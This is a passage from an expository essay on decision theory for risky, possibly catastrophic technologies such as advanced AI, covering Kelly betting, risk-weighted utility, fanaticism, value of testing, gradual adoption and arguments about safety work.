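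At Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud, Judge Kaplan described him as someone who would stake the survival of all life on a coin toss, as Cowen (2024) reports in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Kaplan added that the customers' money Bankman-Fried had risked was not his to use, a separate objection that would apply even to a very good bet.

### Betting a fraction of what you have

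A gambler with a 51% coin can avoid ruin by staking only part of their money. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which share makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the coin pays even money and wins with probability w, someone who always stakes a share f has a long-run growth rate of

w ln(1 + f) + (1 − w) ln(1 − f)

per round. This is highest when f = 2w − 1, which is 2% for a 51% coin. The table shows what happens to a starting wealth of 1 over 1,000 rounds.

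| Share staked each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 100% | about 400 million | 0 |

The average rises as the stake increases to 100%, but the median is highest at a stake of 2%. Staking everything gives an average of 400 million only because there is a chance of less than 1 in 10²⁹² of winning every round.

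The growth rate in Kelly's formula is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. His rule therefore gives the same stake as expected utility theory does for a person with logarithmic utility (γ = 1 in Jones's notation). Someone with γ = 2 should stake only 1%. Their wealth would probably grow more slowly than under Kelly's rule, which gives the fastest growth, but the smaller stake would be right by their own values.

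The rule is of little use when the risk is extinction, because humanity can't risk only 2% of itself on a technology that will kill either everyone or no one. If we take the logarithm of the number of surviving Earths, losing everything is worth minus infinity, and so is any option with some chance of it. The world could end with or without the technology, so the rule can't rank the two options. Jones avoids this problem in his logarithmic case by setting the utility of death at zero.

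### Averages over time

Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over time for one system equals its average across many copies of the system at one moment. In a broader criticism, *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) argues that economists routinely assume this equality where it doesn't hold, and that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists drop the assumption.

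Peters's main example, summarised in a physics-forum post by BWV, is a coin toss that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth of a large crowd of players would be about 130 times their starting wealth, while the typical player would have about 0.5% left. Peters concludes that a person who plays the rounds one after another should care about growth over time, not the average across the crowd.

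The example is a good warning against maximising expected *money*, but expected utility theory doesn't require that. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse the repeated bet, and so would someone with a γ of only 0.5. In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, Quiggin (2020) contrasts expected utility theory, which starts from preferences about uncertainty at one point in time, with Peters's approach, which starts from how things evolve.

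*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) criticised Peters in the journal that had published him. In a post collected by Altmetric, someone who co-wrote a reply in that journal called the approach "faithful to only a narrow subset of preferences". For the coin toss, maximising growth permits only logarithmic utility, whereas expected utility theory also allows for people who are bolder or more cautious. The economists are right on this point. Peters's argument is also weakest for a choice made only once, because there is no long run over which anything could grow.

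### Two kinds of caution

Expected utility theory represents caution only through the shape of the utility curve, so a person can refuse the 51% game only if they value a second Earth less than the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people can reasonably have a second kind of caution. They may agree on how good each outcome is and how likely it is, but disagree about how much weight to give to what happens in the worse cases. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), appeared in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, and Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, sets out the formula. We list the utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. If q₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, and q₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, then

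REU = u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + ...

The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds the value of each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's value.

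Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a start-up with four possible results:

| Result of the start-up | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 20% |
| Moderate success | 4 | 50% |
| Great success | 6 | 29% |
| Amazing success | 7 | 1% |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, just above the job's 4. With r(q) = q², its value drops to 3.10, so a cautious person should take the job. With r(q) = √q, which suits someone who focuses on the better cases, the start-up's value rises to 4.88.

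In the running example, the worst outcome is −900, and there is a 90% chance of doing 1,000 better than that. With r(q) = q², the value is

−900 + 0.9² × 1,000 = −90

instead of zero. The break-even risk falls from 10% to 5.1%. The same person would value a coin flip for plus or minus 1 at −0.5 and one for plus or minus 1,000 at −500, so a large variance is now a reason to avoid a gamble even if its expected value is zero. They would also turn down Cowen's game, in which a 51% chance of two Earths is worth only 0.52 of an Earth to them.

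Some evidence suggests that the utility curve can't account for all the caution people show. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however wealthy they were, expected utility theory implies they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of gaining a billion. This is evidence about how people behave, though, and they could be making a mistake when they refuse the small bet.

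### The Allais preferences

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case for the second kind of caution. In the usual version, people choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
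| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because an 11% chance of winning seems hardly better than a 10% chance. No utility scale fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, preferring A means that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and preferring D means the reverse.

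Buchak's theory permits both preferences. With r(q) = q², they are consistent whenever $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as $1 million. The 1% chance of nothing lowers the value of B by almost 2% of the value of the first million, because it makes that million uncertain, but the same 1% makes little difference between C and D.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses. We can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes in more detail. For example, winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in D, because of the regret. If so, the table leaves out something that matters, and the preferences are consistent. Buchak rejects the last two responses. The problem with redescribing outcomes is that, with enough freedom to do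 it, any choice would fit expected utility theory.

People who call the preferences irrational appeal to Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. In the 89% case, A gives the same result as B, and C gives the same result as D, so under Independence that case should not affect the choice within either pair. Someone who learned that the 89% case hadn't happened would be choosing between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, whichever pair they had started with.

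Breaking the axiom causes trouble when decisions come in sequence. Suppose the technology in the running example has a 5% risk and a 50% chance of never becoming available. If it is available, a person with r(q) = q² values using it at +2.5 and would use it. Before they know whether it will arrive, they value the plan to use it if it does at −21.9, because the 50% chance of the baseline lowers the weight of the possible gain. They would therefore pay 1 now for a ban, then pay another 1 to lift it if the technology arrived. Either way, they would lose money and end up with the same outcome as if there had been no ban.

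A person who thinks ahead wouldn't buy a ban they expected to lift. But unless they could bind themselves to keep the ban, they would be left with a plan they consider worse than the baseline. Buchak argues that no argument, including the charge that people who follow her theory accept sure losses, shows that only expected utility maximisers are rational. The example doesn't prove her wrong, since the loss requires poor planning or a lack of self-control. Such losses are a bigger problem for governments, because today's officials have little power to bind their successors.

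### When caution favours extinction

In the running example, giving more weight to the worst outcome makes the technology less attractive, because the worst outcome is extinction. If something worse than extinction is possible, caution can have the opposite effect. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows this with four possible futures, valued in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future gets under Buchak's theory if r(q) = q^1.5.

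| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew imagines a donor who can lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, with the probabilities of the other three futures rising in proportion. This increases the expected value by about a billion happy years. After adjusting for risk, however, the miserable future gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, so the donor would do better to give to a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity.

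Pettigrew describes this as only moderate caution. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would prefer 36 new species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. The result also holds whatever the starting probability of extinction. It can reverse if the happy future contains enough value besides pleasure, such as art and science, to make that future about 2.5 times as good at an exponent of 1.5, or about 8 times as good at 1.6. It can also reverse if the donation makes surviving futures better as well as more likely.

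Pettigrew then asks whose attitude to risk should count. A climber leading a group of eight on one rope has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. All eight want the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious when there is a risk of serious harm. Buchak goes further and holds that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they were as cautious as anyone reasonably could be. Pettigrew objects that this would let a one-in-a-million chance that someone is extremely cautious decide the matter. But even his weaker principle would extend the case for extinction to donors who aren't cautious themselves.

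Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral assumptions, and says he hasn't decided which conclusion to draw.

One weak point is that Pettigrew's result depends on how the risk function treats chances of one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, while the choices that can teach us about people's caution, such as the birdwatcher's, involve ordinary probabilities. Two people could weigh an even chance almost identically and still disagree about whether preventing extinction is better. For example, the function r(q) = 0.414q + 0.586q² gives an even chance almost exactly the same weight as Pettigrew's does, but it gives the happy future about 26 times as much weight as the miserable one, which makes preventing extinction better.

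### Tiny chances of vast value

An opposite objection to expected value theory is that it isn't cautious enough about long shots. Suppose the technology in the running example also has a one-in-a-billion chance of a gain of 10¹³. This adds 10,000 to an expected value that was zero, so the other outcomes hardly matter.

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any modest benefit and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than having the benefit for certain. In his example, a donor has $2,000 that could either prevent one death from malaria or support research on whether computers in the remote future could run blissful minds indefinitely. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but its expected value is higher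 than that of preventing the death, however small the chance of success.

Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in a million.

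His positive argument starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more seems better still. By repeating this step, we can make the probability as small as we like. If each gamble is better than the one before, then a tiny chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell the same story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then offers another swap on similar terms. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹. Any theory must therefore have one of three unattractive features:

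- Recklessness: some prize is large enough to justify giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of it.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Buchak's theory doesn't avoid recklessness if utility has no upper limit, because caution only raises the size of the prize needed to justify a long shot. With r(q) = q², a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹³ adds only 0.00001 to the technology's value, but the same chance of 10²² adds 10,000.

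A limit on utility prevents recklessness but leads to timidity. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of what we do would then depend on things we can't affect. If wonderful things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Wilkinson raises a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

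Timidity also seems implausible in more familiar cases. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and an engineer offers to change it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. This seems a clear improvement. Now suppose the engineer makes 1,000 changes of this kind, each multiplying the larger number by ten and lowering the smaller one by one. The machine then has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this final machine is no better than the first, in which case it must deny that at least one of the changes was an improvement.

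Another possible solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But whether a probability is that small depends on how we divide up the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different decades, each extremely unlikely, and we can't ignore them all. It also depends on the period we consider. A one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe each day might fall below the threshold, but over 30 years it adds up to about 1%.

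The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring long shots on the grounds that a person lives only once and doesn't have time to play such gambles often enough to win. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about one's own life, but notes that countless people make choices that affect the world, so some of their long shots would eventually succeed. That answer works for charitable donations, most of which fail harmlessly, but not for gambles that risk extinction, because the first loss would prevent anyone from playing again.

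Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles. The first is that options can't form a circle in which each is better than the last. The second is that any outcome could be made better or worse. The third is a minimal dominance principle, which says that an option at least as good in every respect can't be worse. These arguments make a strong case that every theory has some unattractive result, but they don't show that fanaticism is the least unattractive.

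### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

In an earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney suggests a way to keep most of the ordinary advice of expected value theory without its fanaticism. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it offers at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Almost everyone accepts that we must reject dominated options, and Tarsney proposes that we may choose freely among the rest.

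This principle alone rarely settles which option to choose. In the running example, the technology offers a better chance of reaching +100 and the baseline offers a better chance of staying above −900, so neither dominates. But the value of the whole world also depends on many things that the choice doesn't affect and we know little about. Tarsney shows that if we add enough of this background uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often comes to dominate.

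Suppose the background value follows a distribution with exponential tails, which shrink by a constant proportion with each unit of distance from the centre. The table shows how spread out this distribution must be before the technology dominates the baseline.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected value | Average distance of the background from its centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +80 | at least 350 |
| 5% | +50 | at least 730 |
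| 9% | +10 | at least 4,400 |
| 10% | 0 | no amount is enough |

The closer the expected value is to zero, the more background uncertainty the result requires. The result doesn't hold if that uncertainty follows a bell curve, however wide, because the tails are so thin that, far enough below the centre, even a small chance of losing 900 makes very bad totals many times more likely.

The same background also blocks fanaticism. If the background's average distance from the centre is 4,400, a gamble can dominate a certain gain of 1 only if the chance of winning is at least about 1 in 4,400, however large the prize. At longer odds, neither option dominates and both are permissible. The donor in Wilkinson's example could therefore support the research but wouldn't have to.

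The result requires that the option's value and the background value simply add together, that the two be independent, and that the background have heavy enough tails and be wide compared with the stakes. Independence is the hardest of these to defend when the choice could cause extinction, because much of our uncertainty about the total value of the world concerns the human future, which extinction would remove. Only uncertainty about the past, or about life elsewhere in the universe, would clearly remain. Someone who counts only the people alive today can't use even that, because if the technology killed them all, almost nothing they value would remain in the background.

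## What testing, waiting and lowering the risk are worth

In the running example, with a gain of 100, a loss of 900 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, using the technology has an expected value of zero, and so does never using it. Someone with only these two options has no reason to prefer either. But people can usually test the technology first or make it safer, and those options can be worth far more than zero.

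### Learning before deciding

Suppose researchers could find out for certain whether using the technology would end in catastrophe. There is a 90% chance that it would not, in which case people use it and gain 100. Otherwise they refrain and get zero. This plan has an expected value of 90. The value of information is how much the expected value of the best decision rises if people can learn something before they decide. Without the research, the best decision has an expected value of zero, so the value of information is also 90.

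Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, whether the technology is safe or deadly. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the technology is safe in 900 and passes in 720 of those. It is deadly in the other 100 and passes in 20 of those. After a pass, the risk that the technology is deadly is therefore 20/740, or 2.7%, and people should use it. After a fail, the risk is 80/260, or 31%, and they should not. Averaged over all 1,000 worlds, using it only after a pass is worth 0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 54.

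When the risk is exactly at break-even, the value of any such test in the example is

90 × (share of deadly technologies that fail − share of safe technologies that fail)

which here is 90 × (0.8 − 0.2). A coin toss would fail both kinds equally often, so it is worth nothing.

| Risk of catastrophe | Value of using it untested | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|
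| 2% | +80 | 18 | 0 |
| 5% | +50 | 45 | 17 |
| 10% | 0 | 90 | 54 |
| 20% | −100 | 80 | 28 |
| 30% | −200 | 70 | 2 |
| 50% | −400 | 50 | 0 |

Information is most valuable at the break-even risk, because that is where a test result is most likely to change the decision. If the risk starts at 2%, a failed test raises it only to 7.5%, and people should still go ahead. If it starts at 50%, a pass lowers it only to 20%, and they should still refuse.

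The same is true when the possible values follow a bell curve. If the average is μ and the standard deviation is σ, perfect information is worth

σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], with z = |μ|/σ

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. This comes to 0.40σ when the average is zero, 0.08σ when it is one standard deviation from zero, and less than 0.01σ when it is two. Even a noisy estimate, with errors as widely spread as the values themselves, is worth 0.28σ when the average is zero.

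Variance therefore matters to someone who maximises expected value, as long as they can learn before choosing. If a fair coin flip would win or lose them 1, they should pay up to 0.5 to see the result before deciding whether to bet, and up to 500 if the stake is 1,000.

A test can also help when nobody can settle on a probability. If the risk could be anything from 2% to 30%, neither using the technology nor refusing it is better throughout the range. Using it only if it passes the test is worth +75 at a 2% risk and +2 at a 30% risk, and is better than refusing throughout the range. It may still be slightly worse than using the technology untested if the risk is near 2%. We also need to know how accurate the test is, which may be as hard as knowing the risk.

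### Keeping the choice open

Waiting for information makes sense only if people can still act on it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a project would permanently destroy a natural area, and people will later learn more about what the area is worth, the case for developing it now is weaker than the average costs and benefits suggest. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. Neither result requires the decision maker to dislike risk. Preserving the area has option value, the extra worth of keeping later choices open, because people can still develop it next year but can't restore it once they have built on it.

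Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, a company can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one item a year. The item sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773 in today's money. The company should wait, even though building now is profitable on average.

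Delaying a dangerous technology can likewise be better than using it now or never using it. At a 5% risk, using the technology immediately is worth 50, while using it only after it passes the 80% test is worth 67. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the test is worth waiting for if the result arrives within about ten years. At a 9% risk, the values are 10 and 57, and the test is worth waiting up to 58 years for. At the break-even risk, using the technology now is worth nothing, so any delay is worthwhile.

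### The case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how advanced it is, and some can't switch back.

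Society learns about the danger just by waiting. The main numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if one is, that it arrives at a rate of 5% a year. Each year without a disaster is therefore some evidence that none is coming. Half of the sectors using the technology couldn't abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The planner doesn't dislike risk and discounts the future by 4% a year. The old technology improves by 2% a year.

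The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to these assumptions, for a new technology that improves by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Best share of sectors using it (2.6% growth) | Best share of sectors using it (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
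| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch to the new technology first, and the others follow as the danger falls. A technology that improves faster takes longer to reach every sector, because the damage a disaster would do in sectors that can't abandon it grows faster too, along with the benefits. A short delay also gives up little compared with the enormous future benefits.

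This second result is sensitive to the discount rate. With 3.8% growth and 4% discounting, permanent damage from the faster technology counts as much as 500 years of damage at its initial level, compared with about 71 years for the slower one. At a 5% discount rate the order reverses, and by the formula the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The case for starting gradually still holds at 5%. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement favours faster adoption where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

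In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too early if they bore only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a use that spreads disinformation could be very profitable for a social media company. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A simpler alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", which allows the technology in the less dangerous sectors and bans it elsewhere until a set date.

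The model suits harms such as disinformation or cyberattacks better than it suits extinction. A government can keep a technology out of hospitals while allowing it in schools, but a system that could kill everyone is dangerous wherever people first use it.

### A policy in place of a launch date

In Bostrom's model of superintelligence without tests, the best launch date depends on how fast the risk falls. He also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, averaging 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

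If the system already exists, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. Passing would lower that estimate to 24%, and failing would raise it to 64%. Bostrom calculates the best response to every possible series of test results, so the launch date depends on the results. In one scenario, the average wait before launch under this policy is 1.6 years for a system with an initial risk of 1%, 4.8 years for one with a risk of 50%, and 6.1 years for one with a risk of 99%.

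In the same scenario, developers without tests should always wait 6.3 years, and the average risk at launch is 15.4%. With tests, the average wait drops to 4.2 years and the average risk rises slightly to 16.9%. If later safety work is slower, testing instead lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. Tests raise expected utility in both cases, but the gain across Bostrom's eight scenarios is only 0.06% to 3.6%.

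The gains are small partly because the tests are rare and weak. Only two take place in the first 1.3 years, and Bostrom notes that they are much better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones than at separating a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 60 such tests to make a 10% risk ten times as likely as a 20% risk. He also warns that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

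### Making the technology safer

Safety work can reduce the danger as well as measure it. In the running example, each percentage point of risk removed adds 10 to the expected value, so lowering the risk from 10% to 9% justifies spending up to 10, even though the technology's current expected value is zero.

Removing the whole risk would be worth 100, slightly more than the 90 from perfect information, because safety work can make a deadly technology useful, while information only lets people avoid it. The benefits of testing and safety work overlap. Halving the risk is worth 50 and the 80% test is worth 54, but doing both is worth only 67, because halving the risk leaves fewer catastrophes for the test to prevent.

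These values depend on what people would otherwise do. If the risk is 12%, they should refuse the technology. Lowering the risk to 11% is worth nothing because they should still refuse, while lowering it to 9% is worth 10. But if the technology will arrive whatever anyone decides, as Jones assumes when he calculates how much to spend on safety, each percentage point of risk removed is worth 10 at any level of risk. Safety work is therefore most clearly worthwhile when the risk is near or below break-even, or when refusal isn't a realistic option.

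### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can learn about the danger without using the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that some harms emerge only when many people use a technology. For example, a laboratory test of a social media algorithm may show its immediate effects but miss how users change their behaviour over time.

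Gans uses a model with two periods. If a technology is harmful, the chance of finding this out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so waiting reveals nothing. We can apply this to the running example, where the technology is worth +100 per period if it is harmless and −900 if it is harmful, with a 10% chance of harm. If people can abandon the technology, they should use it throughout the economy from the start. The first period is worth zero on average but reveals whether the technology is harmful. The second is then worth 90 on average, because people keep the technology only if it is harmless.

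The chance to learn makes it worth trying the technology even when the first period has a negative expected value. If both periods count equally, people should accept a risk of up to 18% instead of 10%. (The threshold formula in Gans's manuscript would give 22%, but it has a sign error and doesn't match the payoffs in the same proof.)

If people can't abandon the technology, using it everywhere and not using it at all are both worth zero over the two periods. Using it in half of the economy is worth 22.5, because this gives an even chance of discovering any harm while the other half can still avoid it. Gans concludes that when adoption is irreversible and people learn through use, optimists should slow down and some pessimists should speed up.

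This is a good argument for early, limited use when the possible harm is recoverable and grows with the number of users. It doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. A small trial would help only if the danger were smaller too. Otherwise, people have to learn from laboratory tests and weaker versions of the technology, even though both may miss something.

### The people who die waiting

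Waiting for a test has victims too, since people who die before it is complete lose their chance to benefit.

At the break-even risk, however, using the technology untested would have been worth zero on average to the people who died during testing. It would have had a 90% chance of saving some of them and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Their deaths are therefore a reason to speed up the test rather than skip it.

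The objection is stronger when the risk is well below break-even. Suppose 2.5% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's model, and we keep the 3% discount rate. At a 5% risk, the 80% test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about five years, instead of ten. At a 2% risk it isn't worth waiting for, because failing it wouldn't change the decision. So a test's length can matter as much as its accuracy.

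### Tests that miss the failure that matters

A test may be good at finding ordinary faults but useless at finding the one that would kill everybody. In the running example, suppose the test never detects half of the possible kinds of catastrophe, weighted by probability, and catches 80% of the rest. It still wrongly rejects 20% of safe technologies. Passing the test lowers the risk only from 10% to 7.7%, and the test is worth 18, instead of the 54 it would be worth if it caught 80% of all catastrophes.

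The result is worse if the test catches no catastrophes. The actual risk after a pass is then 12%, because the test has rejected some safe technologies and no deadly ones. Someone who trusts the test believes the risk is 2.7% and goes ahead, for an expected value of −18, which is worse than refusing without testing.

Information doesn't make someone worse off on average if they interpret it correctly and can ignore it, but the test in this example misleads its user. Developers can reduce that danger by planting faults to see whether a test catches them, and by combining tests that are unlikely to miss the same faults. But planted faults may not resemble the real one, so people should lower their estimate of the risk by less than the test's record on them suggests.

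### Whether a dangerous future makes safety worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing today's risk of extinction is less valuable if the risk will stay high. Harris summarises his paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*, which begins with a simple model. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and extinction has the same probability, r, in each century. The expected value of the future is then

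v(1 − r)/r

If the risk per century, r, is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If r is 2%, the same change raises it from 49 centuries to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and removing this century's risk would gain one century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth ten times as much when r is 2% as when it is 20%. People who think extinction is very likely can't also assume that a small reduction this century would save an immense future, because later dangers would probably end that future anyway.

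This changes if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by a very safe one. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, a percentage point of this century's risk is worth ten centuries instead of a twentieth of one. According to Harris, Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a change and finds none of them convincing:

- Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has made this argument precise.
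- Richer societies may spend more on safety. But the model behind this claim links danger to consumption, when new technology seems a more likely cause, and more spending might not be enough.
- Settling other planets would protect against some disasters, but probably not against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

A commenter on the summary objected that many people expect a time of perils because of advanced AI, a view the paper mentions only in a footnote. Another replied that one paper can't cover everything and that the idea of a well-behaved AI fixing everything forever is unproven.

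To decide whether to use a dangerous technology, we need to know how much success would lower the later risk, as the objection implies. Cutting the risk at launch by one percentage point is worth 1% of the future that follows a success. If the risk of extinction after a success is still 20% per century, that future is worth four centuries, and the cut is worth only 0.04 centuries. If success lowers the later risk to 1% per century, the future is worth 99 centuries, and the cut is worth 0.99. Anyone who wants to use the technology because it would make the world permanently safer must therefore also put a high value on launching it safely.

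Thorstad's argument also has little effect on the value of protecting people alive today. Most of them will be dead within a century, so what happens after that hardly affects them. Jones's case for spending heavily on safety, for example, doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries.

### Safety that postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present a more radical objection. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher, so she would fall further and perhaps die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

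- A serious failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse we should expect things to go.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
- We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

The premises imply that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

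The argument that failure is certain starts from the claim that safety depends on fallible people. Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the one before, whereas causing damage takes no precision. On this view, even if safety and danger were evenly matched, random fluctuations would eventually give danger the advantage.

These are good reasons to doubt that the risk can ever be exactly zero. But even a failure that is certain to happen eventually may be unlikely during the period that matters. Suppose a failure today would do 1 unit of harm, the possible harm grows by 2% a year, and after 50 years the technology is secure and can no longer fail.

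| Hazard rate of failure | Chance of failure within 50 years | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 99% | 1.23 |
| 5% a year | 92% | 1.29 |
| 1% a year | 39% | 0.65 |

Halving the hazard rate from 10% to 5% slightly increases the expected harm, as the argument predicts, because failure remains very likely and comes later. Lowering it to 1% halves the expected harm, because there is a good chance that no failure happens. Modest safety measures can therefore increase the expected harm even when large ones would reduce it. The table leaves out the benefits of each year without a failure, and including them would favour safety in every row.

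Another reply is that small failures teach people to prevent large ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. Their answer assumes that the climber learns nothing between climbs, which is the point in dispute. But learning from failure doesn't clearly favour more safety, because more safety might prevent the early, survivable failure that would have taught the lesson.

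They also discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village saves 2,000 lives, even though it makes the first attack worse, since that attack is now on the town. They agree that this example refutes any rule based only on the first disaster, but they doubt that AI failures would be so independent of one another.

The objection doesn't apply in the running example, because lowering the risk from 10% to 9% prevents some catastrophes without making the others larger. It applies when safety measures encourage people to build something more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe could attract more funding and bring the worst failure closer. If success becomes worth 200 and catastrophe −1,800, a technology with a 10% risk still has an expected value of zero, and a safety measure that lowers the risk to 9% still helps. But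 if the measure also persuades people to accept a system that would lose 3,000 in a catastrophe, for the same gain of 200, the expected value at a 9% risk is −88.

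## When several parties can each decide to go ahead

Testing a technology or waiting until it is safer helps only if nobody else launches it in the meantime. If ten companies or governments could each launch it, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

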